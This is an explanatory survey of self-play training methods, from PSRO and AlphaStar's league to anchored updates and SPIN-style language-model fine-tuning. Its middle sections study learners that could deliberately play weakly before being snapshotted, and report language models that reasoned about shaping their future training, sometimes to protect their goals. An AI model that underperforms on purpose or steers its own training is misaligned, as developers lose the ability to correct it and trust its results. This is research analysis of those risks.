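The parallel version of PSRO was tested on laser tag, a game in which two agents score by hitting each other with light beams. Pairs of agents were first trained together in the ordinary way, then matched with agents from separate training runs that differed only in their random seed. Their combined score was 34% lower than that of agents that had trained together on the smallest map, and 72% lower on the largest. With the parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. Using only the last policy instead of the whole mixture increased the drop on the smallest map from 5.5% to 14.7%.

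In Leduc hold'em, both versions of PSRO approached equilibrium faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but then levelled off at a higher exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because PSRO draws one complete policy before each game, while the average network in neural fictitious self-play can mix more accurately at individual decisions late in a hand. But PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed opponents, some of which were weak.

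Researchers are still trying to reduce the simulation and data that policy space response oracles (PSRO) require. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the simulated games, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* aims to train the best responses on less data. The policies also don't have to be neural networks. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has large language models write them as code, which people can read.

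### Training on strengths

Training against the table's equilibrium can stop too soon if the aim is to learn the full range of strategies in a game. In the disc game, three agents around the centre can form a mixture equivalent to the agent at the centre, which draws with every opponent. No new policy can beat that mixture, so training ends, even if the three agents are close to the centre and win very little from opponents with obvious weaknesses.

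Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified Nash training to keep such a population growing. Each policy with positive weight in the table's equilibrium trains only against the policies it beats or draws with. In rock-paper-scissors, a mostly-rock policy trains against the mostly-scissors policy but not the mostly-paper one. In the disc game, this pushes the policies outwards, so each gets better at exploiting the policy it already beats. Training them on their weaknesses would push them inwards and make them more alike.

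The method tries to increase what Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity:

*d* = Σ *pᵢ* · *pⱼ* · max(φ(*i*, *j*), 0)

Here *pᵢ* is the equilibrium weight of policy *i*, φ(*i*, *j*) is its payoff against policy *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs. A population of pure rock, paper and scissors has a diversity of one third if a win is worth one point, and one twelfth if a win is worth a quarter of a point. If one policy beats all the others, the diversity is zero. Adding policies that only lose in new ways does not increase diversity.

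Balduzzi and colleagues compared populations by matching each one's best mixture of agents against the other's. In Colonel Blotto and a related game, rectified training beat training with either equal or equilibrium weights over a wide range of training budgets. Equal and equilibrium weights did about equally well, so solving the table brought no clear advantage in these games. The budgets did not include the computation needed to fill in the table.

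Rectified training can miss an equilibrium that the double oracle method would find. Suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others but wins only 0.3 points. Always playing it is the equilibrium. Starting from rock, both methods add paper and then scissors. Against the equal mixture of all three, the fourth move earns 0.3 and every other move earns 0, so the double oracle method adds it. In rectified training, however, rock trains only against itself and scissors. Rock earns 0.5 against that mixture, more than the fourth move, so training leaves it unchanged. The same is true of paper and scissors, so the population never adds the fourth move.

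Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that in some games every agent may have its own narrow weakness. The population could then fill with specialists whose tricks each work against only one opponent.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system, used a league of 12 learners. StarCraft II has three races with different units, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All began as copies of networks trained to imitate human players. Over 44 days, the league accumulated almost 900 players, mostly frozen copies of the learners.

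The main agents are the ones Vinyals and colleagues wanted to use against people. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that the whole league handles badly.

| Learner | Opponents | When it saves a frozen copy | When it restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and main players it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
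| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or sometimes their past versions if it is winning under 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After every saved copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | With 25% probability after each saved copy |

Games against past players used prioritised sampling. When there were no past main exploiters or forgotten players, the main agents spent the remaining 15% on self-play.

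An exploiter can learn a single surprise attack that beats the main agents, without being good at StarCraft in general. It can then save a frozen copy of itself and start again in search of another attack. The copy stays in the league, so the main agents have to keep defending against its attack, which a pool of their own snapshots might never have included.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters in a simplified version of the league. Main agents alone had an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A second measure compared leagues by playing the best mixture of agents from one against the best mixture from another, and the three leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62%.

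The full league also seemed to protect the main agents from cycling. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the main exploiters became less successful over time. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. (Far more groups of three include an exploiter, which explains some of the difference.)

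None of this guarantees an equilibrium. The league chose opponents by win rates and fixed percentages rather than by solving a payoff table for an equilibrium, and each main agent was a single network rather than a mixture. Vinyals and colleagues also note that AlphaStar's anonymous matches against people do not directly measure how exploitable it would be by opponents who could play it repeatedly.

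A later system, described in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gives exploiters specific goals, which makes them better at finding weaknesses. It also trains agents to model what their opponents are doing during the game.

### Fictitious Cross-Play for team games

In a team game, self-play can settle on a policy that no player can improve by changing alone, but that a team could beat by changing together. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls this a local equilibrium. At a global equilibrium, no team can gain even if all its members change at once.

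Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with two players per team, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors, and one of each makes paper. If all four players choose 1, both teams play scissors. A player who switches to 0 alone changes the team's move to paper, which loses to scissors. If both teammates switch, the team plays rock and wins. Learners that adjust separately therefore have no incentive to leave scissors, although its exploitability is 1.

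At the global equilibrium, each team plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Teammates who randomise separately can't do this. They play rock when both choose 0, so the probability of rock is the product of their chances of choosing 0. To play rock and scissors equally often, those chances must add up to 1, so their product is at most a quarter. A team that draws one stored joint policy before each game can play all three equally often.

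Fictitious Cross-Play combines self-play with training against frozen opponents. By default, a main policy plays itself in 20% of games. In the rest, it plays its own past versions and a separate population of counter-policies. Each counter-policy trains against frozen past versions of the main policy, so the agents on its team face a purely cooperative problem. Counter-policies start from scratch or from an early checkpoint, because a copy of the main policy might be stuck at the same local equilibrium. The main policy never restarts, so it doesn't have to relearn basic skills.

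In team rock-paper-scissors, self-play and fictitious self-play got stuck on scissors. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) with equal weights slowly approached the global equilibrium, but only if each new policy started from scratch. Fictitious Cross-Play reached that equilibrium quickly.

Xu and colleagues also tested a three-against-three battle game. Self-play agents stayed at the edge of the map, where a player who advanced alone would face three opponents. Agents trained with Fictitious Cross-Play waited for a chance to attack together. Their estimated exploitability was 10.6, compared with 21.2 for the next best method, and their Elo rating was about 200 points higher. In simulated 11-a-side football, agents trained with the method won over 94% of games against both the hardest built-in program and Tikick, a system that learned partly by imitation.

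The theory covers less than the experiments. For another small team game, Xu and colleagues prove that many common forms of self-play almost always miss the global equilibrium when teams are large, and that learning against a fixed opponent succeeds from every starting point where self-play succeeds and from some where it fails. These results do not show that Fictitious Cross-Play as a whole converges.

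### Population-based training

Population-based training also keeps many policies, but for a different purpose. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes a network. Many learners train in parallel with different settings. In one version, the program does the following at regular intervals:

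1. It ranks the learners by recent performance.
2. Each learner in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random learner from the top 20%.
3. The program multiplies each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continues.

Good settings spread through the population and can change as training proceeds. On three-dimensional navigation and puzzle tasks, this raised average performance to 106% of human level, from 93% for the same number of learners with fixed settings. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the method as greedy, because it favours whatever works best now. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results, while 20 to 40 learners were usually enough.

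Population-based training has also improved a translation system, which had no opponent. The method selects among learners, so a developer who uses it for a game still needs a separate rule for choosing opponents. It does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

Copying winners can reduce even a nearly balanced population to a single strategy. Suppose four learners always play rock, three always play paper and three always play scissors. They all play one another, and after each round the worst learner copies the best. Paper does best at first, then scissors, then rock. After nine copies, no paper players are left. Rock then beats scissors every time, and after six more copies all ten learners play rock, which raises the population's exploitability from 0.1 to 1. Real learners would keep training between copies and might rediscover paper, but copying alone does not preserve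 losing policies that may be useful later. PSRO and AlphaStar's league keep such policies as frozen copies.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, combined population-based training with a rule for choosing opponents. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a three-dimensional team game played from a first-person view. In each training game, two teams of two played on a randomly generated map.

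The matchmaking rule drew teammates and opponents from the 30 current learners, none of them frozen, and favoured those with similar Elo ratings. Separately, population-based training compared pairs of learners and replaced the loser's network and settings with copies of the winner's. It also adjusted how much reward each agent received for events such as picking up a flag, so selection acted on the agents' incentives as well as their policies.

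The trained agents did better than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

Jaderberg and colleagues then asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. On one complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers charted the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their moves to avoid them. After six hours of practice, they could win consistently. When the map changed every game, they found no reliable strategy and won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice.

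## When today's policy becomes tomorrow's opponent

A learner cannot influence a snapshot, because the snapshot's policy never changes. But the learner's own policy will become the next snapshot, so how it plays today affects how hard its later games are. In principle, a learner could get more reward over a whole training run by playing weakly just before the developer copies it.

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner could earn more reward by adopting a policy that its later versions can beat. If it plays each move a third of the time and never changes, it earns 0 per game on average for the rest of training. Suppose it switches to always playing paper. It still averages 0 against the balanced snapshot, as any policy would. Once the paper policy is the snapshot, the learner can earn 1 per game with scissors, then 1 per game with rock once scissors is the snapshot, and so on. Its total reward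 is highest if it never settles at the equilibrium.

In a transitive game where the payoff is the difference between two ratings, weak play only moves reward to the next stage. If the learner has rating *f*ₜ at stage *t* and plays its previous self, it earns *f*ₜ − *f*ₜ₋₁ per game. Over *T* stages of equal length, this adds up to *f*_T − *f*₀, so a weak stage in the middle loses exactly as much as the next stage gains. Playing weakly increases total reward only if the developer keeps the weak snapshot as the opponent for longer than the one before it.

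### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

A learner may never act on such an incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) offer terms for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, which studies algorithms whose behaviour changes the inputs they later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The table applies their terms to self-play.

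| An incentive is | Meaning | In self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would improve performance | Weak play now would bring easier wins later |
| Hidden | The learner would not learn the behaviour, however long it trained | Training gives weak play no credit for the later wins |
| Revealed | The learner would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience | Training does give weak play that credit |
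| Pursued | The learner actually behaves this way | The learner plays weakly before the developer copies it |

A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur by accident. For example, iterated best response produces an extremely weak snapshot in every round of rock-paper-scissors, although nothing rewards the learner for being weak, so a weak snapshot is not evidence that the learner was preparing for its next match.

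### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

Krueger and colleagues built a test so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals to it. In each round, an agent cooperates or defects, and its opponent plays the agent's move from the previous round. The table gives the agent's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
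| **Cooperated last round** | +½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by ½ in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −½. The agent observes nothing, not even its last move, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting.

The researchers set the training algorithm to maximise only the current round's reward, so they intended the agent to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent gives up reward now to improve a later round. The opponent is a single past move rather than a snapshot that plays whole games, but in both cases the agent's earlier behaviour determined the opponent, and the agent can't change it now.

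A short calculation shows why ordinary training hides the incentive. Let *p* be the agent's probability of cooperating, and let *c* be 1 if it cooperated last round and 0 if it defected. Its expected reward this round is

*c* − *p*/2 − ½

Raising *p* lowers this reward, whatever the value of *c*. But if the agent keeps the same *p* for many rounds, *c* averages *p*, and the average reward is

*p* − *p*/2 − ½ = (*p* − 1)/2

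which goes up with *p*. A one-round gradient follows the first formula and treats *c* as fixed, so it pushes the agent towards defection even though the agent then earns less in the long run. In the experiments, agents that trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always defected.

Gradient training against a snapshot works the same way. It credits the result of each game to the moves in that game. If a learner deliberately loses today and wins easily next week, training discourages the losing moves and credits the wins to next week's moves. This protection applies only when weak play worsens the learner's results. Against a perfectly balanced snapshot in rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper does as well on average as any other strategy, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

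### How some learners came to cooperate

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Each agent still updated its own policy using only the current round's reward, and the population-based step ranked agents only by their reward in the last round before copying. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often cooperated.

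The gradient compares two actions after the same previous move, but selection compares agents whose previous moves may differ. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 under the second formula, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. The frequent cooperator scores higher because it probably also cooperated in the previous round, so selection copies it.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. Suppose the program copies agents after every round and one agent switches to defecting. It earns ½ at first, so the program copies it over another agent. The copy also earns ½ in its first round, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector now earns −½ because it defected the round before. One round later both earn −½ while the others still earn 0. If we continue the example, the program soon copies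 cooperators over both defectors.

The researchers suspected two causes of the cooperation: selection over a longer period, and the correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. They tested each with a different algorithm. To test the longer period, they replaced population-based training with an outer training loop that maximised total reward over several rounds. The agents cooperated under this loop too, but not when the period was a single round.

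To test the correlation, they used Q-learning without any population or outer loop. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action brings and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. This one averaged the immediate rewards it had received after each action, and it chose at random 10% of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, it would estimate 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat its previous move mostly receives −½ after defecting and 0 after cooperating, which can make the two estimates almost equal.

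Cooperation can then sustain itself. When the estimate for defecting exceeds the estimate for cooperating, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. The first defection earns ½, but each later one earns −½, which lowers the estimate for defecting until the agent goes back to cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting were both about −0.07. In the other runs it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Some of the cooperative behaviour lasted through runs of 50,000 rounds, but the researchers did not prove that it would last forever. They had started the agent with one invented memory of mutual defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this kind of artificial start, the Q-learner always learned to defect.

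A prediction task gave a similar result for population-based training. A model had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for any single round was 0 for both. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 in the next round. Models trained with population-based training often predicted more than 0.5, which made the next round easier, while models trained the ordinary way did not.

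### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they rotate through the copies after every round. When a learner cooperates, the benefit raises the score of the learner that takes its place, so cooperating no longer gives the first learner an advantage when the program decides which learners to copy.

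Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated more than half the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to users increased their interest in similar articles and changed how often they returned. Population-based training improved accuracy but changed the users faster. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, it produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this effect, and it made learning harder for recommenders trained without population-based training. The users in each copy of the environment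 gradually diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one copy could be poorly suited to the next.

These experiments did not involve competitive self-play, but they suggest a risk in selecting among self-play learners. If a developer ranks learners by their win rates against their own snapshots, a learner whose latest snapshot happened to be weak will look better than it is. Ranking learners by their results against one another, as in the Capture the Flag experiment, removes that advantage. Training each learner against other learners' snapshots would be a form of context swapping and might share its drawback if the learners develop very different styles.

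### Can myopic training produce a myopic agent?

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, calls an agent myopic if it gives no weight to reward after the current episode. The post distinguishes myopic agents from myopic training, which rewards an agent only for the current episode but may still produce an agent that reasons about later ones.

Its example is a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But a sophisticated agent might reason that its predecessor thought the same way. If it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, so it gives up 1 point but avoids the 10-point penalty. The agent would be deliberately using the same kind of correlation that affected the Q-learners.

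A commenter on the post argues that policy-gradient training should discourage this reasoning, because the agent loses a point by refraining and nothing it does now can change its predecessor's choice. The commenter expects a greater risk of collusion from methods that select whole policies, such as population-based training.

An agent may also be unsure which episode it is in. Suppose pressing the button now takes away 10 points in every episode after the thousandth. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past the thousandth episode would not press it, even if it cares only about the current episode. Self-play could create a similar uncertainty, because the learner and a fresh snapshot of it have the same policy. In a zero-sum game, an agent that thought it was equally likely to be either player would expect 0 from every outcome, so it would have no reason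 to try to win.

Developers' choices could also reintroduce incentives across episodes, because developers compare training runs, change settings and keep the models they prefer. This selection is slow and has far fewer candidates than a large population provides. A reward can also depend indirectly on the future. If a judge scores work by its estimated effects months later, a model can earn more by predicting and planning for those effects, even though each training episode ends immediately.

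An agent can behave this way without planning. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number and could not represent the future, yet selection favoured those that cooperated with their future selves. Such behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a learner has long-term goals.

### Influencing the opponent on purpose

Research on opponent shaping tries to produce the kind of influence that Krueger and colleagues wanted to hide. An early method from 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has an agent take account of how its play will change the opponent's next update. Write *V*₁ for the agent's expected reward, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policies. An ordinary learner tries to increase

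*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

while a LOLA agent tries to increase

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next update, which depends on θ₁. Against a snapshot, Δθ₂ is zero and the two goals are the same. When LOLA agents played each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates as long as the other player does. But LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and considers only the opponent's next update.

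Later methods reward an agent over a period in which its opponent updates several times. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this idea to a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. An ordinary learner and a shaper, both based on this model, played five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after each episode to increase its own reward, while the shaper updated only after all five to increase its total reward. The shaper could also see a running count of past outcomes. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

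| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the opponent learned a policy that lost almost every round to the shaper, even though it could have averaged 0 by flipping a coin.

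Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where hunting stag gives the highest reward, but only if both players do it. Ordinary learners usually chose hare, the safer option. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not learn to shape its opponent, so Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that extra information alone does not explain the shaper's success. The study covers only one small model and games with two actions per player.

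In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to learn an agent's update rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own record of play to determine how to change the agent's policy. It has no access to the opponent's policy, rewards or learning rule. The researchers trained the network to maximise the agent's reward over 100 matches against a mixture of opponents, including ordinary learners and copies of itself. They later added opponents they had trained to exploit it.

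In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner and an agent with the discovered rule each cooperated about half the time at first. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the agent's policy frozen after the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The agent therefore obtained the learner's cooperation by continuing to change its policy.

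When two copies with the discovered rule played each other, they reached 99.8% mutual cooperation. The same happened between agents whose rules came from separate training runs. But the method did not produce shaping in Coin Game, a larger game on a grid, where a variant of the rule behaved almost exactly like ordinary learning.

Self-play with snapshots would become a kind of opponent shaping if a training episode continued after a newer snapshot replaced the opponent. The opponent would then "learn" by copying the learner, and the learner's reward would include its games against that copy. Ending every episode before the opponent changes avoids this, although selection over longer periods can still bring back the incentive to shape the opponent.

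### Language models that reason about their own training

A language model may know from its training data how reinforcement learning works, so it could reason about later updates even if its reward covers only the current episode. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports such reasoning in transcripts of GLM-5.3 reviewed for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The transcripts came from standard behaviour tests, not from attempts to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

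GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. In the published examples, the model seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. The researchers warn that similar reasoning could also preserve goals that developers do not want. Højmark and Newman suspect that the model's reasoning about future training grew out of its habit, during reinforcement learning, of reasoning at length about how to earn reward. They base this on reading transcripts, not on an experiment.

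OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some examples the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, while in others it considered that possibility and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes added warnings or disclosures with training in mind, or inferred from its own behaviour what training had rewarded.

The models in both reports were reasoning about how training might change later versions of themselves, not about playing against those versions. Neither report describes a self-play experiment or a model playing weakly to get an easier match later.

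## Anchors, and language models trained against their own earlier answers

A snapshot can also steer training without playing a single game. Training can use it as an anchor, a frozen copy that the learner pays a penalty for moving away from. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and an anchor ρ, it is

KL(π, ρ) = Σ_a π(*a*) · log(π(*a*) / ρ(*a*))

where the sum runs over all moves *a*. The divergence is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as π relies more on moves that the anchor rarely makes. Measured from equal thirds in rock-paper-scissors, the 40/30/30 snapshot has a divergence of 0.01 and always playing paper has one of 1.10.

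### Why an anchor damps the cycle

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays against its current self circles the equilibrium. A penalty for moving away from an anchor near the middle makes it spiral inwards instead.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study a method of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. Each update picks the policy π that maximises

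Σ_a π(*a*) · *q*ₜ(*a*) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

Here *q*ₜ(*a*) is what move *a* earns against the current opponent, α is the strength of the anchor and η is the step size. The last term keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(*a*) ∝ [πₜ(*a*) · ρ(*a*)^(αη) · e^(η*q*ₜ(*a*))]^(1/(1+αη))

With α set to zero, this is the multiplicative weights rule, which cycles.

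Suppose the anchor is the 40/30/30 snapshot, with α = 0.2 and η = 0.1. Once the learner is fairly close to its resting point, each update brings it about 1.8% closer, so a lap of about 109 updates removes 86% of the remaining distance. Without the anchor, each lap would leave the learner about 20% further from equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the distance to the resting point shrinks by at least a constant factor per update if the steps are small enough for the anchor's strength. The last iterate converges, so the developer doesn't need to store old policies.

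The resting point is slightly off the equilibrium. In this example it is 34.0% rock, 34.7% paper and 31.3% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.027. Halving α lowers the exploitability to 0.012, but the learner then gets only 0.8% closer with each update.

If the anchor plays every move equally often, the penalty amounts to the small bonus for varied choices that many training algorithms already include. This anchor is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors but not in most games, where, as *NashDreamer* (2026) points out, keeping it fixed leaves some exploitability however long training lasts.

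### Moving the anchor

One way to remove the shift is to make the resting point the next anchor and start again. In the example, exploitability falls from 0.1 for the first anchor to 0.027, 0.012 and then 0.002 for the next three. Each new anchor is about a third as far from equal thirds as the one before.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this procedure regularised Nash dynamics. It repeats three steps:

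1. Change the rewards. A player who makes a move with probability π(*a*), where the anchor would make it with probability ρ(*a*), pays the opponent α · log(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)). The game stays zero-sum because one player receives what the other pays.
2. Train on the changed game until the policies settle. The changed game has a single resting point, and the researchers prove convergence by finding a measure of distance from it that always decreases.
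3. Use the resting point as the new anchor.

Their example is matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Both anchors start at 99.9% heads, with α = 0.2. The first resting point is 90% heads for the player who wants a match and 26% for the other. Continuing the calculation gives 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads 50% of the time.

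The DeepNash system learned to play Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. Its network trained for a fixed number of steps with each anchor, then moved gradually to the next, and it used no pool of past opponents. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on an online platform, which placed it third among the platform's human players, and beat existing Stratego programs in over 97% of games.

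These results do not show how close DeepNash came to equilibrium. The proof covers exact updates, not a neural network, and finding a best response in Stratego is computationally infeasible. The network also gave every legal move some probability, which produced occasional blunders, so the researchers added rules that removed very unlikely moves.

### A running average as the anchor

An anchor that plays every move equally often is a poor guide when most moves are bad, because it keeps pulling the learner back towards them. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replace it with a running average of the learner's own weights. After each update, the anchor's weights θ_anchor move a small fraction τ of the way towards the learner's weights θ:

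θ_anchor ← (1 − τ) · θ_anchor + τ · θ

As the learner stops playing a bad move, the anchor slowly shifts away from it too. But if the learner swings from rock to paper, the anchor still partly favors rock, which dampens the swing.

The researchers illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player must walk across a grid to the square for its chosen move before time runs out, or forfeit. Most routes end in a forfeit, so a uniform anchor whose strength declined over training pulled the learner towards forfeits early on. By the time the pull was weak enough for the learner to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to keep the learner's choices varied, and the learner settled near a single move. With the running average, the anchor's strength could stay constant, and the learner stopped forfeiting and then kept cycling close to the equilibrium. In most of the games tested, the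 method ended up less exploitable than the uniform anchors.

This method has less theoretical support. Sokota and colleagues had tested a trailing anchor in small games, where they could average the probabilities of individual moves. Averaging a network's weights is a substitute, and the averaged network may not play like an average of the old policies. *NashDreamer* also reports that no convergence result is known for magnetic mirror descent with an anchor that switches or weakens over time.

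### Learning to beat one's previous answers

Anchors are standard in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. They subtract a KL penalty from the score for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this training. The penalty is mainly meant to keep the model close to its starting point, not to prevent cycling.

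Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, uses the frozen copy as both anchor and opponent. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already learned from a set of prompts and human answers. In each iteration, the latest snapshot πₜ writes its own answer *y′* to every prompt *x*. A new model π then learns to tell the human answer *y* from *y′* by minimising the average of

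ℓ( λ · log[π(*y*|*x*) / πₜ(*y*|*x*)] − λ · log[π(*y′*|*x*) / πₜ(*y′*|*x*)] )

where ℓ(*z*) = log(1 + e^(−*z*)), which falls as *z* rises. Each logarithm measures how much more likely the new model is than the snapshot to give that answer. The loss therefore falls when the model shifts probability from the snapshot's answers to the human ones. The new model then becomes the next snapshot.

Chen and colleagues prove that training has nothing left to gain once the snapshot's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. They also show that an ideal update would give

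πₜ₊₁(*y*|*x*) ∝ πₜ(*y*|*x*) · [π_human(*y*|*x*) / πₜ(*y*|*x*)]^(1/λ)

Suppose people answer a question with A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the model gives A 40% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of A rises to 62%, 72% and 76% over the next three iterations. The gains shrink as the share approaches 80%.

Training may not reach a fixed point even when one exists. By the same formula, a λ below 1 makes an ideal update overshoot the human share, and a λ below ½ makes each overshoot larger than the last. Real updates are less extreme because training stops long before the ideal solution.

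Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations. The first iteration added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later ones progressively less. Training longer against the first snapshot improved the score less than replacing that snapshot with a newer one.

The fixed point also limits how good the model's answers can get, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The model learns to imitate its target data, and the objective doesn't reward answers for being better than the human ones. In these experiments, the "human" answers came from dialogues generated by an OpenAI model, so the limit was set by another model's output.

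### Instability near the ceiling

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with SPIN. If the model's answer is identical to the human one, the two logarithms cancel and the loss is the same for every policy, so it no longer guides training. The loss also depends on probabilities relative to the snapshot, whereas the model generates text from its absolute probabilities. A human answer can therefore become more likely relative to the snapshot's answer and still be the less likely of the two. In one iteration, nearly half of the examples showed this mismatch between training reward and answer probability.

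Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, *y*₀, written by the initial model and kept throughout training. It minimises the average of

ℓ( α · log π(*y*|*x*) − α · log π(*y′*|*x*) ) + β · ℓ( α · log π(*y′*|*x*) − α · log π(*y*₀|*x*) )

The model learns to rank the human answer above its recent one, and its recent one above its original one. The second comparison still provides a training signal when the first no longer does. The original answers, which Wang and colleagues call an anchor, act more like a permanent opponent, since training rewards the model for moving away from them. The formula also drops the comparison with the previous snapshot's probabilities.

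The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks for a model that started at 38.6.

| Iteration | SPIN | T-SPIN | T-SPIN without the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 41.8 |

SPIN peaked at iteration 2 and then declined, while T-SPIN kept improving. The last column suggests that the original answers account for much but not all of the difference. Nearly 90% of T-SPIN's total gain came from two of the ten benchmarks, one on school mathematics and one on following instructions.

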